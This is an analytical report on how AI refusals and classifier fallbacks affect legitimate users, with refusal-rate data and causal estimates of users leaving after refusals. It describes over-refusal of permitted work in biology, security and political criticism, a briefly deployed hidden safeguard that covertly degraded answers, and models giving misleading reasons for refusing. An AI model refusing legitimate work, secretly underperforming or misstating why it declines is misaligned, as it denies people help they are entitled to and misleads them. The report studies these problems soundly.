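# Do AI refusals deter legitimate use or push users toward less safe systems?

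## What would count as deterring users, and what as displacing them?

A refusal is a response in which an AI system declines all or part of a request. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build refusals into their public chatbots to make it harder for people to use AI to build weapons, break into computers or hurt themselves. A provider's refusal policy consists of the rules, training and filters that determine which requests its system declines. No policy perfectly separates harmful requests from legitimate ones. A poisoner and a paramedic may ask about nerve-agent poisoning in the same words, and a system that refuses one will often refuse the other. An over-refusal is a refusal of a request that the provider's own policy gives no reason to block.

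If the paramedic then drops the matter, the refusal has deterred a legitimate use. If she instead gets her answer from a rival chatbot, a reference book or a model with hardly any safeguards, the refusal has displaced the use, which means it has moved to another place, tool or method rather than ended. Whether displacement makes anyone less safe depends largely on where the use moves.

### How a system declines

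Developers train models to decline certain requests, but these refusals can vary because a language model chooses its words partly at random. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of two public collections of chatbot conversations, found identical prompts that the same model refused in one conversation and answered in another. Refusals can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to be more conservative with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and to extend this caution to more "dual-use" requests, which could serve good or harmful ends.

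A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the model, that screens requests and answers and blocks those it scores as risky. The user may then get an error message instead of an explanation. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked several models to repeat Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 declined some in ordinary prose and others with an error code and a line about limiting access "for safety reasons".

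Some providers send flagged requests to a less capable model instead of blocking them. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, which it first released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology questions go to Opus 5 and flagged hacking questions go to Opus 4.8. Users see a notice when the model switches. If they have turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. OpenAI gives users the choice by default. While an extra safety check runs on certain GPT-5.6 models, users can click a button to retry with a faster, less capable model.

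Some refusals are hard to recognise. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 16 models' responses to harmful prompts into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They judged each response by what it delivered, because a response can state a refusal and then answer anyway, or the reverse. They also sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason given: none, a lack of ability, the provider's rules, or the wrongness of the request. They suggest that the reason may affect whether people rephrase, change their plans or lose trust, though they tested models, not people. Dai and colleagues found responses that neither repeated the passage nor indicated a refusal, so a user may never know that there was anything to retry.

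### Why providers accept some over-refusal

Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and a provider can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are likely benign, a band it calls the safety margin. A wider margin catches more of the harmful requests that look almost innocent, and someone who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the cybersecurity margin much larger than in any earlier launch. When researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, which blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more routine coding and debugging.

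Anthropic restricted biology more heavily. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) called the launch-day checks "deliberately conservative", and Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched with almost all biology queries blocked. The company says it did this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because the alternative was to withhold the whole model from everyone for weeks or months while the classifier improved. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

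That is a reasoned trade, but only one side of it is based on a count. The number of fallbacks, which Anthropic can count, doesn't show what the affected users did next or how many others stopped bringing their questions.

### One question, six responses

A nurse might ask at what dose a common heart drug becomes toxic for a patient with failing kidneys. Her question falls near the boundary between clinical medicine and toxicology. Since August, Fable 5 has let through more clinical questions but still sends toxicology to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same division for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5 has no biology fallback. If a classifier labels her question as toxicology, it is applying the policy as written. Her request is still legitimate, so counting only over-refusals in the strict sense would miss some of the legitimate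 users whom refusals hinder.

Suppose that the system declines outright, or that she expects it to. She has six courses open to her.

| Response | What the nurse does | What the provider's log holds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | Expects a refusal and keeps the question to herself | Nothing | Deterred |
| Gives up | Reads the refusal and does without the answer | Question, refusal, silence | Deterred |
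| Retries or rewords | Sends the question again, or adds that she is a nurse | Both attempts and both responses | Displaced to another wording |
| Moves to another provider | Asks a rival chatbot with similar safeguards | Question, refusal, silence | Displaced |
| Moves to a less guarded model | Asks a model that declines fewer risky requests | Question, refusal, silence | Displaced |
| Uses a non-AI source | Rings a poison centre or opens the hospital's drug guide | Question, refusal, silence | Displaced |

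Four of the six rows look the same to the provider but differ greatly in what they mean for the patient. A nurse who gives up may guess at the dose, while one who calls the poison centre may get better advice than any chatbot would have given her. A user can also respond in several of these ways in turn, as when the nurse rewords her question twice and then calls the poison centre.

Providers often recommend rewording a refused request. OpenAI advises people to narrow the request and leave out unnecessary detail, but warns that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed. Adding honest context is different from disguising a request, but someone reading a log may not be able to tell which the user did.

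Moving a question to a less guarded model is less safe only if that model is also capable enough to do damage or unreliable enough to mislead the nurse. The usual example of a less guarded model is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, with its safeguards removed. But Opus 5 also answers questions that Fable 5 will not, and Anthropic allows this because Opus 5 has less knowledge that would help an attacker.

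### Refusals met and refusals expected

When an AI refuses a request, the log holds the user's question, the refusal and whatever she typed afterwards, so researchers can measure re-engagement, meaning whether she sent another message at all. If she expects a refusal and never types the question, researchers can't tell her apart in the logs from someone who had nothing to ask.

Lawyers call activity lost in this way a chilling effect. On the conventional account, it occurs when fear of legal punishment or of a privacy harm keeps someone from doing something lawful. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, traces this account to a 1978 article by Frederick Schauer. Applied to AI, the term covers any fall in legitimate activity that comes from expecting to be blocked, watched or punished. Penney thinks the conventional account is too narrow, because chill also shapes what people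 do by making them conform to what they take to be the norm. A nurse affected in this way still asks a question, but a blander one about "medication safety in older patients", and the log records an ordinary exchange.

The analogy with law is loose, since a refused question usually wastes only a minute, but the consequences can be more serious. If OpenAI flags a series of requests as risky, it may temporarily apply extra checks to everything the account sends to certain models, whatever the subject. It may also limit access during a review for developers who use its models for security work, and it concedes that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate research. Anthropic charges for some biology requests that its classifiers block before any output appears. Each of these rules gives a careful professional a reasonable motive to hold back a borderline question, but the rules aren't evidence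 that people do so.

A refusal can also lead users to expect more refusals later. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages, most of them from 2023, that 36 undergraduates had donated. Responses in which ChatGPT declined before attempting the task were associated with lower later use, at least as strongly as errors were. The sample is tiny, the model is long out of date, and many of those responses may have been about ChatGPT's abilities rather than safety. The study still illustrates why deterrence is hard to detect in logs. If a refusal in February leads a student to ask less in March, the March log records the lower use but not its cause.

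### Compared with what?

To say that a refusal caused the nurse to leave is to make a claim about something that did not happen. The right comparison is between what she did after the refusal and what the same nurse, with the same question, would have done had the system answered. Kireyev writes the average of that difference as

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

where T = 1 marks a conversation in which the model refused, Y(1) records whether the user sends another message after a refusal, and Y(0) whether the same user would have sent one after an answer. Nobody ever observes both for one conversation. Kireyev's substitute is to compare near-identical prompts that the same model happened to refuse in one case and answer in another.

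The choice of comparison can greatly change the estimated effect of refusals. For Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, users whose first request was refused were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than other users. When Kireyev compared similar cases, the gap shrank to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the response, so the raw gap overstated the effect of refusals.

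Even if done perfectly, this comparison would miss the chilling effect. Both the nurse who met a refusal and the nurse who got an answer had decided to ask. They faced the same refusal policy and had the same reasons to expect trouble, so comparing them can't show how that expectation affects what people ask. Measuring the chilling effect requires comparing what people ask under the existing policy with what they would have asked if the provider had been more permissive and they had known it.

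Complaints are a poor substitute for either comparison. They come only from people who recognised a refusal and cared enough to write, and some of those people got their answer a minute later by rewording the request. Complaints leave out the nurse who went to the drug guide without complaining and the one who never asked. They also don't show what the people who complained would have done if they had received an answer.

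Counting the users of uncensored models fails as a measure of displacement for a related reason. People choose these models for privacy, for price, because they enjoy tinkering, or for requests that every mainstream provider declines, and many would use them under any refusal policy. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, model two decisions: whether to send a risky prompt at all, and which model to prefer given that it may refuse. In their data, from a site where people vote between two models' answers, proprietary models refused more than open-source ones but still held larger market shares because their answers were better. A model's popularity therefore reflects both its refusals and its quality. A small audience for uncensored models also wouldn't prove that refusals displace nobody, since the nurse may have gone to a search engine.

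### The diversion ratio

Economists who study mergers face a similar problem. When one product becomes less attractive, they want to know where its lost customers go, and they use the diversion ratio, which Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, define as the switchers to a given alternative divided by all the leavers. (Criminologists have a related measure for crime that moves when police guard one spot.) For a refusal policy it becomes

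diversion ratio = gain at the alternative ÷ loss at the restricted system

with both changes measured against what would have happened without the restriction.

In an invented example, a chatbot would have received 10,000 legitimate questions about toxic doses in a week, but a stricter filter cuts this to 9,000, a loss of 1,000.

| Where the lost questions went | Gain | Diversion ratio |
|---|---|---|
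| Another provider with similar safeguards | 400 | 40% |
| A less guarded model | 50 | 5% |
| A non-AI source | 350 | 35% |
| Nowhere | 200 | 20% |

The last row matters as much as the others. Conlon and Mortimer urge researchers to attend to the "outside option", which in their field means buying none of the products, because leaving it out makes every lost customer appear to have gone to a competitor. Here the outside option covers users who consult the drug guide and those who leave the question unasked, and together they account for more than half of the loss.

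Now suppose the less guarded model also cut its price that week and gained 3,000 questions as a result, so its traffic rose by 3,050. Attributing the whole rise to the filter would give a diversion ratio of 305%, which is impossible because at most 1,000 questions left the filtered model.

The count should be of requests, not accounts. A count of accounts would miss a nurse who takes only her toxicology questions elsewhere, because she keeps her subscription and uses it for shift rotas. Someone who rewords a request and gets an answer has not left, so she does not count toward the ratio.

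Conlon and Mortimer show that a change in quality can reveal diversion just as a change in price can, provided the change makes the product more attractive to no one and doesn't alter the appeal of the alternatives. Refusals could break both conditions. A school may choose a chatbot because it is strict, and a well-publicised tightening of refusals may make more people aware of uncensored chatbots.

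The ratio also describes only the people who left because of a particular change. In one set of car-market data that Conlon and Mortimer examined, the estimated share of departing buyers who would buy no car was around 30% lower when a model was withdrawn than when its price rose slightly. A survey that asks people what they would use instead if ChatGPT closed may be just as poor a guide to what they do when its filter becomes slightly stricter.

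## How many legitimate requests are refused, and whose are they?

Published refusal rates from 2025 and 2026 range from one request in ten thousand to nearly every request, mostly because the sources counted different things and chose different requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a safety report, covers refusals of test prompts that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. Anthropic's launch announcement for the model counts sessions instead. Outside testers at Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and the benchmark Agents' Last Exam ran into refusals while grading the model, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, collects their figures. Dai and colleagues counted how often models from OpenAI and DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia passages on social issues.

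| Measurement | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's harmless test prompts, sent to Fable 5 through the developers' interface (API) | Prompt refused | 0.01% |
| The same test on Claude.ai | Prompt refused | 0.49% |
| Dai and colleagues, social issues, 2025 | Passage refused | 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the model |
| Anthropic's early data on Fable 5 | Session with at least one fallback | Under 5% |
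| Artificial Analysis, ten general tests of Fable 5 | Task with a fallback | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | Task refused or rerouted | About 35% |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | Question refused | Nearly 100% |

Going by the first two rows, over-refusal is almost solved. Like Anthropic's set, older public test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request to "kill" a Python process. Fable 5 evidently refuses few such prompts across the 16 policy areas and seven languages in Anthropic's set. But Anthropic ran the test with model switching on, so a prompt that Opus 4.8 answered in Fable 5's place presumably counted as answered.

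The gap between the two rows also shows the effect of the standing instructions Anthropic adds to every Claude.ai conversation. With them, Fable 5 refused about one more of every 200 harmless prompts and responded safely to about three more of every 200 harmful ones. This tradeoff would be good if harmful and harmless requests were equally common, but in real traffic they are not.

### Requests and sessions

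A session can hold many requests, and one flag is enough to put it among the "under 5%". If every request had the same independent chance *p* of triggering a fallback, a session of *n* requests would contain at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If, for illustration, each request had a 0.05% chance of triggering a fallback, a chat of five questions would have a 0.25% chance of at least one, and a coding session of 100 requests a 4.9% chance. A system with fallbacks in just under one session in 20 could therefore have them on only one request in 2,000. Only the session rate comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, and it doesn't measure the share of questions that trigger a fallback.

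Real flags are not independent. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model, and a user who switches back may trigger the same check again because the original request is still in the conversation. Flags therefore cluster within sessions, so a given rate of flagged requests affects fewer sessions than the formula predicts but disrupts those sessions more.

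The same flag can also have different consequences in different products. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker model normally answers the flagged request. The API refuses it by default, unless the developer has set up a fallback. A pharmacist using hospital software built on the API might therefore get no answer to a question that Opus would answer for a colleague on Claude.ai.

### How Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards

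At launch on 9 June 2026, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of advanced AI, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four bands: clearly safe, probably safe, ambiguous and plainly harmful. Finding a software flaw is ambiguous, since it could help a defender or an attacker, while building a chain of exploits is plainly harmful. The classifier blocks the ambiguous and harmful bands, along with many probably safe requests because of its safety margin.

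In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It says it went further because it was worried about well-funded attackers and because its models were getting better at real scientific tasks. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was better at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy than AI systems built specially for work on proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 for the time being.

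Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after a suspension of nearly three weeks, with the stricter cybersecurity classifier. The classifier flags more harmless coding requests, but Anthropic did not say how many more. By Anthropic's own tests, the bypass that prompted the change had given away little, because weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws. Ordinary programmers therefore have more harmless requests flagged because of a gap that Anthropic itself considered within the safety margin.

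Anthropic took a different approach in the biology update it announced on 7 August. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules about what it should block, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, built new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research. Lowering the threshold alone would have let through more harmful requests along with the harmless ones. The rewrite aimed to help the classifier distinguish a patient's question about a blood test from a question about altering a virus. The classifier continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design.

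The 85% reduction applies only to biology fallbacks, as measured in Anthropic's tests. How far all fallbacks fell depends on how many of them concerned biology. If the other categories did not change,

fall in all fallbacks = 0.85 × biology's earlier share

A 67% fall in total fallbacks, for instance, would mean that biology had accounted for about 79% of them (0.67 ÷ 0.85). If biology had accounted for half, the total would have fallen by about 43%.

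The launch figure of under 5% of sessions is a poor guide to the current rate because it predates both the July classifier, which raised the number of fallbacks, and the August one, which lowered it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor dated 1 September, extra safeguards remain in both fields. Anthropic still tells users of both versions to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity.

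### Why most blocked requests may be harmless

Fallback counts include both harmful and harmless requests. If harmful requests are rare enough, most of the requests blocked by even an accurate filter will be harmless.

Suppose a provider receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones, which makes 950. It wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,000, which makes 4,995. Of the 5,945 blocked requests, 84% are harmless. In general, if *h* is the share of harmful requests, *c* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags,

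harmless share of blocked requests = f(1 − h) ÷ [f(1 − h) + ch]

The result is sensitive to all three numbers. The variations below are also invented.

| Filter and traffic, per million requests | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 950 | 4,995 | 84% |
| Wider margin: catches 99%, flags 2% of harmless requests | 990 | 19,980 | 95% |
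| More precise filter: catches 95%, makes 85% fewer false flags | 950 | 749 | 44% |
| Original filter, ten times as many harmful requests | 9,500 | 4,950 | 34% |

The wider margin stops 40 more harmful requests but blocks 14,985 more harmless ones, or about 375 for each additional harmful request stopped. That may be justified if one of the 40 could lead to an epidemic, but it is absurd if the worst of them is only mildly offensive. The more precise filter lets through no additional harmful requests, which is why providers retrain classifiers as well as adjusting their thresholds.

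A filter can have a high harmless share and still work well for most people. In the original example, 99.5% of harmless requests go through. The filter could produce that average by blocking 0.5% of each user's harmless requests, or by blocking half of the harmless requests from 1% of users and none from the rest.

### Biologists and security staff

The benchmark results suggest that Fable 5's fallbacks were much closer to the second pattern. Vals AI scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal marked as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took Fable 5 from second place to 94th. A drop that large means the model refused at least 38% of the questions. These tests predate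 the August update, and exam questions may not represent what scientists ask. Still, they show that a model can seem almost unrestricted on average while refusing a large share of questions in one field.

Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company has since said that false positives are rarer in biology than in some other categories, and gives this as a reason for billing users for some of the biology requests it blocks. Both statements can be true because Anthropic counts a flag as a false positive only if the request falls outside what the classifier is meant to block. A vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus falls within it, so reducing false positives won't help her. She would have to use a weaker model or get her organisation approved for looser safeguards.

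A biology filter can also affect people outside the laboratory who don't think of themselves as doing biology. The software developer Osmani lists requests that Fable 5 passed to Opus, in his view for no good reason, including one for a statistics calculator for clinical trial data. The calculator needed arithmetic, but the medical vocabulary around it may have triggered the check. An anecdote like this can't establish how often this happens.

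Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 and 5.5 can restrict routine work by cybersecurity defenders. Users can scan source code for weaknesses and triage security problems, but requests to write exploits, look for flaws in compiled programs or carry out penetration tests, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems, may fall back to Opus 4.8. ALICE, a firm that Anthropic engaged to attack very similar safeguards before Fable 5's launch, found that they blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently. A penetration tester might therefore have trouble learning which requests will work.

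Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised Claude Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

### People who criticise governments

Political requests raise a different problem because the models themselves decline them, often without a separate filter. The most detailed evidence comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026, the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

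The study covered ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them. For each jurisdiction, the researchers picked four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or party, and the government in general. They wrote seven prompts and sent each one to every model five times per target. Technical failures reduced the planned 14,000 responses to 13,524.

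Two of the prompts asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests when the target was in a restrictive jurisdiction and 14% when it was in a permissive one. Responses that avoided the task, such as a limerick with no criticism in it, counted as refusals. Automated classifiers sorted the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

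The researchers sent every request from an Australian internet address, so no Thai or Saudi law applied to the person asking. Gemini 3 Pro still cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it declined to write a flyer about the king. Some refusals gave a general policy against criticising named leaders as the reason, but the same models wrote flyers attacking Donald Trump or King Charles. A user who believed such an explanation would be misled about which requests the model refuses.

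When the researchers asked for opinions about governments instead, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. But models were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, often because of the danger to the protester. Concern for protesters' safety may also explain why models refused some of the flyers. The audit can't identify the cause. Writing as a member of the Board in *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor thinks poor checking by the companies could account for many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

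The audit tested models only in English, with the cloud companies' additional content filters switched off, so its figures may not match what people experience in an app, such as a dissident writing in Thai on her phone. It also doesn't measure how many people make such requests. It does show that refusal rates vary by subject, and that models more often refuse to write criticism of the governments most likely to punish it.

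Refusals on political subjects also change over time. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, which tests models every two weeks on the same 3,121 texts about 421 social issues. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. Other changes came without an announcement. GPT-4.1's refusals of material about Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and in early September GPT-5 began to refuse material about abortion pills. Texas legislators had just passed a bill on mailing those pills, but the timing doesn't show that the bill caused the change. Someone who writes about abortion could have started getting refusals from GPT-5 that month even though its overall refusal rate hardly moved.

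### Refusals that users cannot see

All the rates above count only refusals that somebody noticed. For its first two days, Fable 5 had a safeguard that Anthropic designed to go unnoticed by users. If a classifier detected work on advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. The original system card disclosed this in a passage that Anthropic later replaced. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* preserves the passage. The methods included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

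AI researchers objected within hours. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, told his followers it was "appalling" to lose access in this way. Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. It said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it to find its limits, whereas a hidden one can be aimed more narrowly (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). In its full statement, Anthropic warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while the company improved it (ClaudeDevs, *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*).

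The hidden version would therefore have produced a lower refusal rate but left the people it affected worse off. A researcher who sees a refusal can reword her request or try another model, but if she unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer, she may build on it or conclude that her idea doesn't work. People whose requests the safeguard never touched had no way to confirm that, so any poor answer about AI development could look like sabotage.

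## Do users leave the conversation after a refusal?

Some people who would have kept writing after an answer stop after a refusal. The main evidence is Kireyev's November 2026 analysis of chatbot logs, in which the net loss ranged from about 17 of every 100 refused conversations to too few to detect, depending on the model and who was using it.

A provider could directly measure whether refusals drive users away by answering a random half of the requests it would normally refuse and comparing how many users in each half wrote again. But it would have to give answers that its policy forbids, and nobody outside the company could run the test. Kireyev instead looks for cases where chance had already determined which of several similar requests were refused and which were answered.

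### How chance decides who gets refused

A model may answer a borderline prompt in one conversation and refuse it in another. Two conversations with Vicuna-13b, an early open chatbot, opened with the same request for a violent speech from a gangster to his younger brothers. In one, the model refused and the conversation ended there. In the other, it wrote the speech and the user continued. The second user may simply have been more talkative, so this pair alone can't show that the refusal made the difference, but an average over many pairs can show the effect of refusals.

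This method works only if models respond inconsistently to the same prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models several times each. At the randomness setting used in most of Kireyev's conversations, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the prompts, depending on the model, got a different kind of response at least once in five tries. Responses varied for 89% of the requests touching on copyright and for none of the 15 about self-harm. The method therefore tells us about how people react when a model refuses a request it might have answered, and much less about how they react when a model refuses a request it always turns down.

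Kireyev used 354,127 English-language conversations with 15 models, from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a 2023 research demo where visitors picked a model from a list. WildChat comes from a free site that offered OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their chats. Four models appear in two pools of conversations, which makes 19 combinations of model and pool, or "cells". Seven cells oversample risky opening prompts by design.

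An AI judge decided whether the first response in each conversation was a refusal. The outcome is whether the user sent another message. Each opening prompt has a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool and an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The analysis includes only prompts with a risk score above 0.01, because plainly harmless prompts score almost zero.

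### From matched pairs to an estimate

The most direct method pairs each refused conversation with an answered one whose opening prompt is nearly the same in content and risk. The method is easy to trust but discards most of the data. For Vicuna-13b, it yielded only 61 pairs from 537 refusals. Matching on the risk score alone yields more pairs, but some make little sense. One pair matched a refused request for Python code to destroy the world with an exam question about the facial nerve, and people who ask such different things probably differ in how long they chat.

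The headline figures come from a "doubly robust" estimator, which uses every conversation. It relies on two predictions, both learned from the logs. The first, e(X), is the chance that the model refuses a prompt with features X. The second, m₀(X), is the chance that the user would write again after getting an answer. Each conversation then contributes a number, ψ:

if the model refused: ψ = [Y − m₀(X)] ÷ p

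if the model answered: ψ = −[e(X) ÷ (1 − e(X))] × [Y − m₀(X)] ÷ p

Here Y is 1 if the user wrote again and 0 if not, and p is the model's overall refusal rate in that cell. The estimated effect is the average of ψ over all conversations.

The first line compares what a refused user did with m₀, the prediction of what similar users would have done after an answer. The second line corrects errors in that prediction. If answered users leave more often than m₀ predicts, m₀ is too high and the first line exaggerates the loss, so the second line reduces the estimate. The fraction e ÷ (1 − e) gives more weight to answered conversations that resemble refused ones. A prompt with a 50% chance of refusal gets a weight of 1, and a prompt with a 5% chance gets about 0.05. Dividing by p converts an average over all conversations into an average over the refused ones.

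"Doubly" means that, in large samples, the estimate is right if either prediction is accurate. The estimate can still be wrong if X omits a cause that affects both who gets refused and who leaves.

### A worked example

One user asked the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo for the synopsis of an *Encanto* episode in which Mirabel hypnotises her cousin Dolores into acting like a dog. The model refused, and the user wrote nothing more. Ten conversations in this cell opened with the same text, and the model refused in nine of them and answered in one.

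Its refusal rate across the cell's 36,410 conversations was 16.32%. For the refused conversation, the predicted chance of another message after an answer was 0.293, so

ψ = (0 − 0.293) ÷ 0.1632 ≈ −1.8

The user who did get the episode also left without another word. For that conversation the predicted chance of refusal was 0.497 and the predicted chance of another message 0.371, so

ψ = −(0.497 ÷ 0.503) × (0 − 0.371) ÷ 0.1632 ≈ +2.2

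The refused conversation moves the estimate towards a loss. The answered one moves it the other way, because it suggests that people who send this prompt tend to leave anyway. Averaged over the cell, ψ is −0.134, a loss of 13.4 percentage points.

Kireyev splits the data into five parts and predicts each part from the other four, so the two predictions of re-engagement differ even though the prompts are identical. The predictions are also rough. The model refused this text nine times in ten, but the predicted chances of refusal were only 50% and 56%. A prediction of 90% would have given the answered conversation nine times the weight. Such errors matter less when scattered over thousands of conversations, but they are a good reason to check the headline figures against simple matching.

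### What the estimates show

Thirteen cells had enough refusals and enough similar answered prompts to pass Kireyev's precision test. In the table, "general" and "risky" refer to the two WildChat samples. The values in the last column are approximate and were calculated from the study's error thresholds.

| Model and conversations | Effect of a refusal (points) | 95% interval | Would have written again after an answer |
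|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (risky) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 | 34% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (risky) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 | 27% |
| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 | 30% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (risky) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 | 31% |
| GPT-4o (general) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 | 18% |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 | 30% |
| GPT-4o (risky) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 | 10% |
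| GPT-4o-mini (risky) | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 | 15% |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini (general) | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 | 3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (risky) | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 | under 2% |
| Llama-13b, base model (LMSYS) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 | 7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (risky) | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 | 25% |

In the first seven rows, the interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the loss. Of every 100 people whom GPT-4o refused in general traffic, about 18 would have written again after an answer, and between 10 and 11 did so after the refusal. The loss amounts to 42% of the conversations that would have continued, though it is small in percentage points because most of the 100 would have left after any first response. Across the seven rows, this share ranges from about a quarter to a half.

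The other six rows are not six findings of no effect. Very few users sent GPT-4.1-mini a second message even after it answered the first, so refusals could lower that rate only slightly. Its interval is very narrow, but it is still consistent with refusals having ended a third or more of the few conversations that would have continued. The interval for GPT-3.5-turbo is so wide that it rules out very little. Kireyev attributes that model's positive estimate to persistent users who retried requests it had refused. Treating every conversation as independent would make the estimate statistically significant, but a few people account for many of the conversations, and adjusting for this makes the margin of error more than six times as large.

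Llama-13b, a base model with no chat or safety training, is the model for which refusals most likely had no effect. Kireyev takes this as a sign that users' aversion to refusals arises with safety-trained models. But when a second AI judge classified the refusals, the estimate for Llama-13b became a small but statistically significant loss of 2.4 points.

The raw differences in how often users continued are misleading. For Koala-13b, refused users were 21 points less likely to continue. Matching on risk alone reduces this gap to 16 points, matching on near-identical content as well reduces it to about 11, and the doubly robust estimate is 3. The raw gap is clearly too large, but 3 may be too low, given the gap that remains between the closest pairs. For GPT-4o-mini in the risky sample, refused users were 2 points more likely to continue in the raw data, but an estimated 5 points less likely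 after adjustment.

### Why GPT-4o has two results

GPT-4o's estimated loss is 7.6 points in the general sample and 2.9 in the risky one, though both estimates cover the same version of the model on the same site in overlapping months. Kireyev drops the low-risk prompts from both samples before estimating the losses, so despite the samples' labels, harmless questions don't explain the larger figure. Among the remaining prompts, the median risk score is higher in the general sample (0.18) than in the risky one (0.14).

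The drop was smaller in the risky sample partly because fewer of its users would have continued anyway. Only about 10% would have written again after an answer, compared with 18% in the general sample. Refusals stopped 29% of the conversations that would have continued in the risky sample and 42% in the general sample, a much smaller relative gap than the one between 2.9 and 7.6 percentage points. Kireyev attributes the difference to the two samples having drawn different users. Chance could also explain it, since the two intervals overlap. If the samples are independent, a difference this large would occur about 7% of the time even if the true effects were equal. In any case, a company can't use another site's logs to work out how many users its own refusals drive away.

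### Where the comparison could fail

When two prompts are identical, only chance and the user's settings can make the model refuse one and answer the other. But most refused prompts have no identical match, and for those the estimate depends on the embedding and the risk score capturing everything relevant. They could miss wording that marks a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. In that case, the estimate will be wrong if people who use jailbreaks are refused more often and also give up earlier or later than other users.

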